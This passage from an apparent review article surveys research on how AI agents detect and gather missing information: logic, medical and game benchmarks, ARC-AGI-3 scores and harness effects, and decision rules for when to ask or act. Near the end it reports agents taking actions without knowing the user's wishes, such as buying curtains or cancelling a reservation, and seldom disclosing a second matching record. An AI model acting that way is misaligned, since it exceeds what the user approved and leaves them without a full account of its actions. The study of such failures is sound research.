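To test whether the models failed because they were weak at logic or planning, Li and colleagues kept only the problems for which a model had solved at least one complete version. On planning, Gemini's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, so weak planning explains some of its errors but not most. On logic, accuracy hardly changed for any model, but this is only weak evidence against poor logic as a cause. The answer to a complete logic problem is either true or false, and many problems had several complete versions, so a model that guessed would usually get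 at least one right, and the check removed almost no logic problems.

Noticing that information is missing and identifying what is missing also seem to be largely separate abilities. Models that were better at recognizing that a logic or planning problem was incomplete were only slightly better at picking the missing fact (correlations of 0.09 and 0.11). On planning problems, models rarely noticed the gap. When allowed to answer "not sure", GPT-4o did so in 0.7% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%, although 41.8% of the problems were incomplete.

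### Misjudging how much is missing

Most real tasks are missing more than one fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends the logic problems to two or three missing facts. Its test suite, MT-InfoSeek, also covers mathematics, gene regulation, medical guidelines and Twenty Questions. The models it tests include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and a range of open-weight models. They are newer than those in *QuestBench* but older than the models of autumn 2026.

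The researchers first asked the models how many more facts each logic problem needed, with possible answers from zero to four and an option for "not sure". On average, the models called only 0.6% of the problems complete. Every problem in this set was incomplete, so a model that always reported a gap would have made no errors of this kind. The result therefore doesn't show that the models can tell complete problems from incomplete ones, although it looks like a big improvement on *QuestBench*.

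Models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. Their average accuracy fell below 50% when two or more were missing. When exactly two were missing, models underestimated the number over four times as often as they overestimated it. The answer options can't explain this bias, because two were below the correct number and two were above it. An agent that makes the same mistake with the sales report would realise that it had to ask something, but would assume it had everything it needed once it knew the client.

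### Choosing the wrong questions

In the next test, models had to name the missing facts. They could choose up to four attributes, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched the smallest sufficient set. No model did this in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. This measure is strict, since a model that picks both necessary facts and an unnecessary third gets no credit, even though it would have enough information. But accuracy rose only modestly when the researchers told the models how many facts to pick. The models did have some idea of what they needed, because a random guess among the 703 possible pairs of 38 attributes would almost never be right.

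Models did far better when they could ask one question at a time and see each reply. GPT-5 got enough information in 97.5% of the problems with two missing facts. It asked 3.9 questions on average, with no penalty for extra ones, so it didn't need to identify the exact set of missing facts. With the same total number of questions, models also often learned more of what they needed when they spread the questions over several turns than when they asked several at once. This is another reason to be wary of counting turns, as *ClarEval* does.

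An unhelpful first question did little harm if the second was useful. The researchers compared conversations that began with a useful question with those in which only the second question was useful. The share of conversations that ended with enough information differed between the two groups by at most five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models, and by at most ten for the other two. Because this comparison leaves out conversations in which both questions were unhelpful, it shows that agents can recover from a bad first question but not that they usually do. Agents were more likely to recover when their reasoning in the first turn had considered asking about more of the necessary facts. Merely stating that information was missing made almost no difference.

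Agents sometimes ask questions that can't tell them anything new. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapts Battleship for two players. The Captain tries to sink hidden ships on an 8×8 grid, using up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions. The Spotter sees the whole board and answers the questions. Forty-two people played in pairs, and three models then played Captain on the same 18 boards. The answers to 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have told the Captain anything new. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions.

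*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents AR-Bench, in which models question five murder suspects, solve riddles and guess four-digit codes. In one murder case that GPT-4o failed to solve, it asked suspects whether they had noticed anything unusual, whereas in a case that it solved, it asked one of them about touching the candlestick used as the weapon. In a riddle about a man who commits a murder and watches his double be executed for it, GPT-4o asked whether the man had meant his twin to be blamed, and then asked nearly the same question again, whether he had framed his twin. After 25 rounds, GPT-4o's questions had settled only 51.2% of the key points in the murder cases and 44.0% of those in the riddles.

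Undergraduates did much better than GPT-4o on AR-Bench, while GPT-5 played Battleship at least as well as the average person. The games are different, but GPT-4o is also an older model, which may explain much of the contrast.

Models sometimes think of a better question than the one they ask. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested whether small open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, could identify one of the world's 40 largest cities by asking yes-or-no questions. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning, in which they typically considered five to ten possible questions per turn. They asked the best of these in only 19% to 36% of turns.

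This figure makes the choices look worse than they were. Pedrozo and colleagues judged each question by its realised gain, which depends partly on luck. In one condition, the best question considered gained 1.40 bits on average, although no yes-or-no question can have an expected gain above 1 bit. Many of these "best" questions must therefore have been unlikely guesses that happened to be right, such as naming the correct city early. A fairer test would compare expected gains.

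### Asking in the wrong order

In the logic problems, the order of the questions doesn't affect what the agent knows at the end, but in medicine one finding often determines which question is worth asking next. MT-InfoSeek includes 59 diagnostic procedures from textbooks and guidelines, written as decision trees. For a patient with pelvic pain, the next step depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic, and a path through the tree may continue with a pregnancy test and then a laparoscopy (a keyhole examination of the abdomen). The researchers withheld the last one to four findings on a path. The model didn't see the tree and had to ask for the findings it needed before recommending a diagnosis or treatment.

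Models that asked questions in the order of the tree reached the right recommendation more often, even among conversations that covered every necessary finding. The share of necessary findings a model obtained was the best predictor of its accuracy, and question order was generally the second best.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* concludes that asking questions in the wrong order lowers accuracy. But a model that already knows the guideline will tend both to ask in the right order and to recommend the right treatment, so the order may reflect medical knowledge rather than cause success. The researchers partly addressed this by giving models the text of the procedures, and the pattern remained. They did not directly test the effect of order by presenting the same findings in a different order.

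The order in which an agent gathers information would matter more in a real clinic. The evaluation gives the same weight to asking how long the pain has lasted as to requesting a laparoscopy, but a doctor who starts with the laparoscopy puts the patient through a procedure that a simple question might have made unnecessary.

An agent that can act between questions also has to decide when to ask. In Battleship, Llama 4 Scout tended to ask all 15 of its questions at the start, before its shots had revealed anything. People and GPT-5 asked several early and kept some for later, when they could ask about the parts of the board that were still unclear. They used about eight questions per game, while the weaker models used 14 or 15. But human pairs who asked more questions generally scored higher (a correlation of 0.68).

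### Stopping too early

In the interactive logic problems, the instructions said that the initial facts were insufficient and that the model had to ask questions before answering. Many models still answered too soon. These are some of the results with three missing facts:

| Model | Had enough information | Answered correctly | Average questions | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
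| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high reasoning effort) | 90.3% | 95.3% | 5.1 | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0% | 84.3% | 4.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0% | 69.8% | 3.2 | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 | 23.3% |

The two Gemini models asked roughly three questions when three facts were missing, so almost every question had to uncover one of them. Qwen3-30B asked more questions than either Gemini model but gathered enough information less often, which suggests that its main problem was its choice of questions. Unlike the Gemini models, GPT-5 usually asked more questions than it needed. The extra questions didn't affect its score, but a busy manager would notice them.

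Accuracy largely hides how often a model answers without enough information, because each logic problem's answer is either true or false and a guess is right half the time. If Gemini 3 Flash were always right on the 40.5% of problems where it had enough information and guessed on the other 59.5%, it would score 40.5% + 59.5% ÷ 2 ≈ 70%, close to its actual 67.5%.

How soon a model stops asking questions also depends on the task. In the gene problems, the model knows the rules by which genes switch each other on and off, and it asks about the starting state of individual genes. In one version, it must predict whether a particular gene ends up on or off. With four facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 3.9 questions on average and had enough information in 90.5% of runs, while GPT-5 asked 2.9 and had enough in 51.5%. This reverses their order on the logic problems. gpt-oss-120B, which asked five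 questions about Alice, asked fewer than one about the genes. It had enough information in 4.5% of runs and was right in 50.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of seven models on the medical problems. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an agent that asks enough questions on one kind of task will do so on another.

The number of questions an agent asked mattered more when more facts were missing. Across the 14 models in the main comparison, the correlation between the average number of questions and the share of runs with enough information rose from 0.19 with one missing logic fact to 0.66 with three. In the two versions of the gene problems, it reached 0.77 and 0.97 with four missing facts. This is partly because an agent that asks two questions usually can't collect four facts. Meanwhile, the correlation between the quality of the first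 three questions and success fell from 0.60 with one missing fact to −0.05 with three.

Asking more questions is not enough by itself. When Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 100 rounds instead of 25, its success at guessing codes rose only from 8% to 18%, and its results on the murder cases and riddles improved little. Its measured progress towards a solution grew by 45.8% in the first 50 rounds and by 6.7% in the next 50.

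### Getting stuck among similar candidates

In MT-InfoSeek's version of Twenty Questions, entropy falls quickly at first, because a question such as "Is it alive?" rules out much of the list. It then levels off while several similar candidates remain. In games with everyday animals, places, foods and objects, four of the models finished with as much uncertainty as a choice among roughly two to six equally likely candidates. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the four, named the correct answer in 47.8% of games.

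Questions with a clear answer become harder to find late in a game. "Is it alive?" separates a cup from a cat, but "Do people drink tea from it?" doesn't separate a cup from a mug, and "Is it large?" could get either answer for both. As the games went on, most models' questions had no clear yes-or-no answer for a growing share of the likely candidates. Some of the stronger models still did well because they could use the reply "pass" to narrow the list.

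The small models in the city game also gained less information per turn as fewer candidates remained. The size of the set doesn't explain the drop, because the best yes-or-no question about three equally likely cities has an expected gain of 0.92 bits, close to the 1 bit from splitting 40 cities evenly.

A more likely cause is that models fail to keep track of which candidates remain. Pedrozo and colleagues tested models on the game with only their earlier questions and answers, and again with an up-to-date list of the remaining cities, maintained by a second model. With the list, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B needed 7.1 turns on average instead of 14.9, and Llama 3.1 8B needed 9.3 instead of 18.7. Even a perfect player would need about six turns, so Qwen played almost perfectly with the list. In Twenty Questions, the models never had the list of candidates, which probably made the final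 stage harder. An agent that has to remember which of the manager's drafts it has already ruled out would face the same difficulty.

An agent can also get stuck by testing only answers that might be right. Suppose it guesses the code 1958 in AR-Bench and learns that three digits are in the right place and the fourth isn't in the code. Any of the four digits could be the wrong one, and any of six unused digits could replace it, so 24 codes remain. If the agent changes only the last digit and tries 1950, it could be correct, and it would gain about 1.5 bits of information on average. Guessing 1902 can't be correct, because it changes two digits, but it would gain about 2.1 bits on average. Repeating 1958 would gain nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that models often repeated guesses with digits they should have known were wrong, and that in the riddles they tended to ask about facts already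 given in the puzzle.

This resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The behaviour of the *InteractComp* agent that asked only about features of hockey resembles it too. But none of these studies was designed to test for that bias, and an agent that had forgotten earlier replies would make many of the same mistakes. A direct test could record which answer the agent rates most likely before each question, and count how many questions could have ruled that answer out.

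### Misusing the answers

An agent can collect nearly all the information it needs and still not use it. Without written reasoning or a list of the remaining cities, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify a city, which left little more than one candidate on average. Yet it named the right city in only 8% of games and nearly always ran out of turns. With reasoning switched on, it won 94% of games. The instructions may partly explain the failures, since they included "avoid questions that reveal the specific target", which could be read literally as a ban on naming a city. However, Llama 3.1 8B won 81% of games with the same instructions and no reasoning step.

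MT-InfoSeek separated the use of answers from the choice of questions by giving different models the same finished game of Twenty Questions. One model had asked all the questions, and each of the others read the transcript and guessed the object. Stronger models were right more often, although they all had the same information. Similarly, models whose questions were about equally informative in the same games differed considerably in how often they named the object. The transcript test doesn't show why the weaker models failed. They may have overlooked a reply or not known enough about the object to recognise it from a correct description.

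AR-Bench includes a similar test, in which several models drew conclusions from dialogues that Llama 3.1 70B or 405B had conducted. Their scores varied most on the riddles, and larger models generally did better. The riddle scores are crude because they measure how many characters a model's explanation shares with the reference solution. The errors in the code game are easier to interpret. GPT-4o misunderstood the feedback in 61% of the games it lost, and in 55% it failed to work out where a correct digit belonged.

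The Battleship study improved the models' questions and left the rest of their play unchanged. A program had the model propose up to ten questions per turn and chose the one with the highest expected information gain. The share of useless questions fell from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o. But their scores for hitting ships, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03.

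When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, both above GPT-5's 0.72. The replies evidently contained useful information that the two models couldn't turn into good shots. In a separate test, Llama 4 Scout played the Spotter and answered only 68% of simple questions about the board correctly, even though it could see every ship. A model that makes these mistakes with the whole board in view is unlikely to infer the positions of hidden ships from a few replies.

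GPT-5 gained little when the program chose its questions or shots, so this weakness may already be less common in stronger models. On the logic problems in MT-InfoSeek, models answered correctly when they were given every necessary fact, so their failures there also came from not collecting the facts.

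## Can agents discover a goal that nobody states?

If a manager forgets to name the client, the agent can ask, because the manager knows who it is. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent has no user to ask and isn't told the goal. It has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens.

### A game without instructions

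The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the agent sees a frame at the start of each turn, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent then takes one action, and the game doesn't change until the agent acts. Depending on the game, the agent may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click any of the 4,096 cells.

The agent receives the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and is asked to reply with an action. It isn't told what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. The designers also removed clues that depend on outside knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and green doesn't mean "go". Each game is identified only by a four-character code, such as ls20, and its name is kept secret because it might give away the goal. Players can rely on basic ideas such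 as objects, symmetry, gravity and that some things move with a purpose.

Suppose a game shows a blue square, a wall and two hollow shapes. The agent presses the first key and the square moves up. It has learned what the key does, but not whether it should bring the square to the left shape, the right shape or both. Almost every move lets the agent test its ideas about the rules by comparing the next frame with its prediction. But it gets a clear test of its guess about the goal only when a level ends, so it can fully understand the controls without knowing the goal.

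The order of the levels makes the goal easier to discover. The first level is a tutorial, simple enough that an agent pressing keys at random sometimes finishes it. Later levels add rules and combine them with the earlier ones. An agent that finishes the first level by luck can make a good guess about the goal if it remembers what it did.

### How people play

The Foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and let them play the games for 90 minutes without instructions. Ten people tried each game, with about 20 minutes for each attempt. A game qualified for the test only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games because every game met this threshold, not because every person can solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9, so people who failed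 often gave up well before the time limit.

The Foundation sets the standard for each level at the median number of actions used by the people who finished it. This excludes people who never finished, so the standard is harder to reach than a median of all testers would be. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, not 100%.

The Foundation also estimates the fewest actions a player would need if they already knew the rules and the goal. The gap between this number and the best first attempt measures how much exploration the game requires even from good players. If someone who knew a level could finish it in 12 actions and the best newcomer needed 20, learning the level took eight extra actions. These counts measure how much people explored, but not which ideas they were testing.

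### Working out a score

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the human standard. Thinking and tool calls that don't change the game are free. In the version of the scoring rules from April 2026, the score for a completed level is

level score = min(1.15, human actions ÷ agent actions)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent finishes four of the five:

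| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.00 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 7 ÷ 15 ≈ 47% for the game. A game's score can't be higher than the weighted share of levels the agent finished, so this agent could have scored at most 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 67%, however quickly it played. The final result is the average score over all games.

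The limit of 1.15 stops an agent from making up for many slow levels with one very fast one. The paper's stated maximum score for a level is 115%, but the formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%. The discrepancy affects only agents that are faster than people.

A middling score can have very different causes. An agent would score 40% if it matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck, or if it finished all five with about 1.6 times as many actions as people. The score counts exploration and execution actions together, so it doesn't separate an agent that was slow to discover the goal from one that discovered it quickly and then played badly.

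The Foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human median on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would score only about 4%. This is true for a strong agent but less so for the first models tested, whose total scores were below 1%.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The Foundation scores commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, called the semi-private set, and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different rules.

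When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, its *Results* page showed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra had two scores on ARC-AGI-3, one for each harness the ARC Prize Foundation used. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

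The Foundation published the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports scores from both harnesses for newer models, and these agree with the Foundation's own table where the two overlap:

| Model | Month of result | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
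| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100.0% |

A score of 100% means that GPT-6.2 Astra finished every level of every game and, on average, needed no more actions than the human standard. The ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when models have only their notes, but falls slightly behind when their reasoning carries over. So many models score close to 100% in the second column that it is no longer a good measure of which one explores better.

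Not every recent model can discover an unstated goal yet. In the Foundation's table, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and in October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

### What the agents had forgotten

OpenAI had already suspected the harness in July, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on simple-looking puzzles when it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two ways the official harness caused the model to lose earlier information.

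The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, keeping only its past moves and some brief notes. The model therefore had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about the last 42 frames. The human standard for one late level in a public game is about 50 actions, so a model playing that level as well as a person would no longer have been able to see the first frames by the time it finished.

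OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning and summarising older material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two changes, so it's unclear which helped more. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since both are features of a service it sells. But the Foundation later tested GPT-6 Astra on hidden games and found a larger gain from the same two changes.

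The Foundation's figures for Astra at different levels of reasoning effort help to explain the gain:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,100 | about $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,300 | about $18,100 |
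| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |

Thinking less before each move lowered Astra's score by 24 points with the standard harness, but by almost nothing when its earlier reasoning was preserved. A likely explanation is that an agent without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again each turn, which takes a lot of thought, whereas an agent that kept its conclusions only needs to choose the next move. Thinking less per move also made the standard runs more expensive, because Astra needed more moves.

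Forgetting doesn't explain all of the earlier failures, though. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two settings recovered 25 of the 87 points between its score and a perfect one on the public games, and 25 of the 35 points between its score and the average human tester's. For GPT-6 Astra, they recovered nearly all the points it had been missing. Better memory seems to help most when a model can already draw the right conclusions but loses them. The model itself also improved, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra when both had to rely on notes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports the gain with the standard harness, not the 99.9% headline.

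Whether a harness that preserves reasoning is fair depends on what one wants to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reply in which François Chollet, who designed the test, objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Accepting such settings seems reasonable, since a person playing the game doesn't forget their plan after each key press. The standard harness still has an advantage for researchers, because outsiders can read the notes it carries forward. Preserved reasoning is opaque, so they can't use it to check what the agent believed about the goal at each turn.

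The same kind of forgetting probably affected other tests of information gathering. In the city guessing game, Qwen3-30B needed half as many turns when a second model kept the list of remaining cities for it. An agent can keep such a list in a file, as a person could easily do on paper.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry in which the agent tries a short series of actions to test an idea about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, ruled-out ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available after the conversation has become too long for the model's memory. The entry used an openly available model, ran on a single graphics card without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, including some reinforcement learning,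 so it can't be attributed to the files alone. But a record of ruled-out ideas is close to what an agent needs to maintain a set of candidates when nobody can list them in advance.

### Can an agent win without exploring intelligently?

A high score on the 25 public games is weak evidence of intelligent exploration. The Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, without exploring. Agent designers can also study these games and build in strategies that suit them.

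Crude search can make some progress on unfamiliar games. In a trial competition in summer 2025, the winning entry, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those. The runner-up built a map of every frame it had seen and how each led to the next. Both explored as widely as they could to increase the chance of stumbling on a winning combination. They scored 12.58% and 6.71% on three hidden games, far above what leading language models scored at launch, although the language models were not tested on the same games.

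The semi-private results are much harder to explain this way. The designers aimed for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, although tutorials can be easier. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. Agents also can't search for long, because their actions are capped at five times the human median and the scoring formula squares any inefficiency. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which an agent that tried everything could not do on games it had never seen.

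ARC Prize's analysis describes a different approach by Astra, which turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Some researchers have built harnesses that require a model to do something similar. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and then writes the game's rules as a program. It checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, revises the program when they differ, and uses it to plan its moves.

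With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% in the official harness and 38% with OpenAI's settings. The 95% is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. Scores on the public games also cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to hidden ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation has reason to doubt that such gains carry over to other games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the others. With a Duke University harness that lets the model search its own history with code, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game. In another, it scored 0% with and without the harness. When ARC Prize awarded a prize in the summer, it noted that one competitor had also found results on public games to be a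 poor guide to the leaderboard. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. This is further evidence that the harness can matter as much as the model, but a perfect score would mean less on public games than on hidden ones.

The idea behind the Duke harness has done better than the Foundation's early trial suggested. Alexis Fox, who helped develop the harness, and co-authors won first place for best paper in the 2026 competition, according to Faisal. Their approach gives the model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. Tufa Labs won the competition itself with a score of 72.56%.

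Agents can still search heavily without losing points, because only actions in the game count. An agent with an accurate program of the rules can try thousands of moves inside the program before making one. People plan ahead too, but much less. Astra learned from fewer actions than most people, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The Foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to about $20 a game.

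### From games to ordinary work

ARC Prize warns that the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and aren't as open-ended as the real world. These scores therefore don't show that agents can now find out what people want.

The most important difference between games and work is probably that a game's winning condition is part of the environment, so a player who explores enough will eventually find it. At work, the goal may exist only in the user's head, like the manager's choice between two clients. Exploration can't reveal a goal like that, which is why long searches didn't help the agents in DiscoBench.

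Mistakes also do more harm outside a game. A player can press a key just to see what it does, then undo the move or restart the level, and lose only a few actions. An agent can't send the report to Northgate just to see what happens. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can only make progress by acting without a stated goal, but in Liu and colleagues' simulated shop, one agent that did this bought curtains without knowing what the user wanted.

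There is little direct evidence on how well skill at discovering a game's goal carries over to working out what a user wants. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games but met only about 43% of the requirements in PersonaCUABench when users described web tasks in their own words. Some of that shortfall came from simulated users who changed or contradicted the task, and the two tests used different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't measure transfer. It does show that a model can be excellent at discovering the goal of a game and still often fail to do what a user wanted.

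Parts of the skill should be useful at work. A software agent that has to learn how an unfamiliar program behaves is in much the same position as a player, since it can run the program, compare the result with its prediction and try again. The lesson about memory probably applies more widely, because an agent that loses its reasoning between turns will forget why it ruled out the second draft, whether the reason came from a game, a file or the manager.

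At work, an agent can't count on a clear signal of success. An email program, for example, reports that a message was sent even if it went to the wrong client. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a new level appears when the agent has done the right thing, which confirms its guess about the goal before the harder levels begin.

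## When should an agent look, ask or act?

Suppose the manager wants the third draft to go to "the client", and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance this means Northgate. The agent can send the draft to Northgate, ask which client the manager means, or look for a clue in the sent mail. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong email would do, and how much a question would bother the manager.

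### What a reply is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before acting the value of information. Suppose that reaching the right client is worth 10 and that sending the report to the wrong one costs 20. Guessing is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the agent asks and the manager knows the answer, the result is worth 10 minus the cost of the question. Before that cost, acting with the reply is worth 9 more than acting without it, so the agent should ask if the question costs less than 9. If a wrong email did no harm, guessing would be worth 7 and the reply would add only 3. The reply removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty in both cases, so the agent can't use information gain alone to decide whether to ask.

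The table extends the example to other kinds of mistake. The last two columns give the confidence above which the agent should guess, first when the penalty for asking a question is 1 and then when it is 5, perhaps because the manager is in a meeting.

| If the agent picks the wrong client | Value of guessing at 70% | Value of a reply | Guess above (question costs 1) | Guess above (question costs 5) |
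|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can correct the mistake at a cost of 4 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 75% | always guess |
| The work is wasted but does no harm | 7 | 3 | 90% | 50% |
| The mistake costs 20 | 1 | 9 | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| The mistake costs 200 | −53 | 10 | 99.5% | 97.6% |

In the last row, guessing is so risky that an agent should do nothing if it can't ask. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the reply is worth 10, not 63.

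An agent can sometimes avoid asking a question by looking first. Suppose completing the task is worth 10, a question carries a penalty of 1, and a search of the sent mail carries a penalty of 0.2 and has an even chance of identifying the client. Searching first and asking only if the search fails has an expected value of 10 − 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.3, compared with 9 for asking straight away. The agent should search first whenever the chance that the search finds the answer, multiplied by the penalty for a question, exceeds the penalty for the search. If only the manager knows the answer, that chance is zero, so the agent should ask without searching.

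Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a procedure. The model estimates how likely each reading of the request is, proposes a few questions and predicts the possible replies. For each question it then calculates

net value = Σ P(reply) × (value of the best action after that reply) − value of the best action now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value and acts when no question has a net value above zero. This procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions in tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. One alternative was to ask until the model's confidence passed a threshold tuned for each task.

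The procedure has no threshold to tune, but someone has to decide what success, failure and the user's time are worth. It also relies on the model's own probabilities, which can be as far off as GPT-5's were in *InteractComp*. An agent that is 97% sure when it shouldn't be will guess in most rows of the table.

Another weakness is that the procedure considers only one question at a time. Suppose the manager has left out both the client and the draft, so six emails are equally likely, and a wrong email loses 20. Guessing would lose 15 on average, so doing nothing is better. If the agent learns only the client, three emails remain and guessing would still lose 10 on average; if it learns only the draft, two remain and guessing would lose 5. Neither reply has value by itself, but the two together are worth 10. An agent that judged each question separately would therefore give up without asking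 either.

### A standard that doesn't use probabilities

Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule for actions such as cancelling a reservation. Each request relies on certain claims. For example, "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" relies on only one reservation matching the name. The rule lets an agent act only if each claim is settled, resolved or disclosed before the user loses the chance to object.

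A claim is settled if what the agent has seen shows that it is true, as when a complete list contains only one reservation. It is resolved if the agent raised a doubt about it and the user either answered or told the agent to go ahead anyway. It is disclosed if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. An agent could, for instance, cancel one reservation, mention that a second one matches, and offer to restore the first.

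Zhao and colleagues' rule applies however small the doubt is. If an agent is 99% sure which Sophia Silva the user means, it should cancel straight away under the table's third row, but under this rule it must still look or ask. The user has to answer some unnecessary questions as a result, but the agent doesn't need to estimate a probability, which models do badly. The stricter rule seems sensible for actions that nobody can undo, and excessive for a draft that the manager will read anyway.

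Agents could spare users many of those questions by acting and telling them about the second record, but they rarely did. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 older agents, some acted more often. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two records, 11 told the user about the second one in at most half of those runs.

### When two situations look the same

No rule can help an agent tell apart two situations that look identical. Suppose one airline database contains one Sophia Silva and another contains two, but the search tool returns only the first match. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything the agent can look up is the same in both cases, it is equally likely in both to act before asking a question. The agent chooses each move based on what it has seen so far, so if the first search returns the same result in both cases, it has the same chance of making each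 possible second move, and so on.

A warning in the agent's instructions can't solve this problem. If the warning makes the agent act 30 percentage points less often when there are two reservations, it does the same when there is only one. To hold back only when there are two, the agent needs a different lookup or an answer from the user.

The experiment covered 16 kinds of request, with 36 older agents and three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the share of runs in which agents took the irreversible action.

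| What the search returned | 36 older agents | Three newest models |
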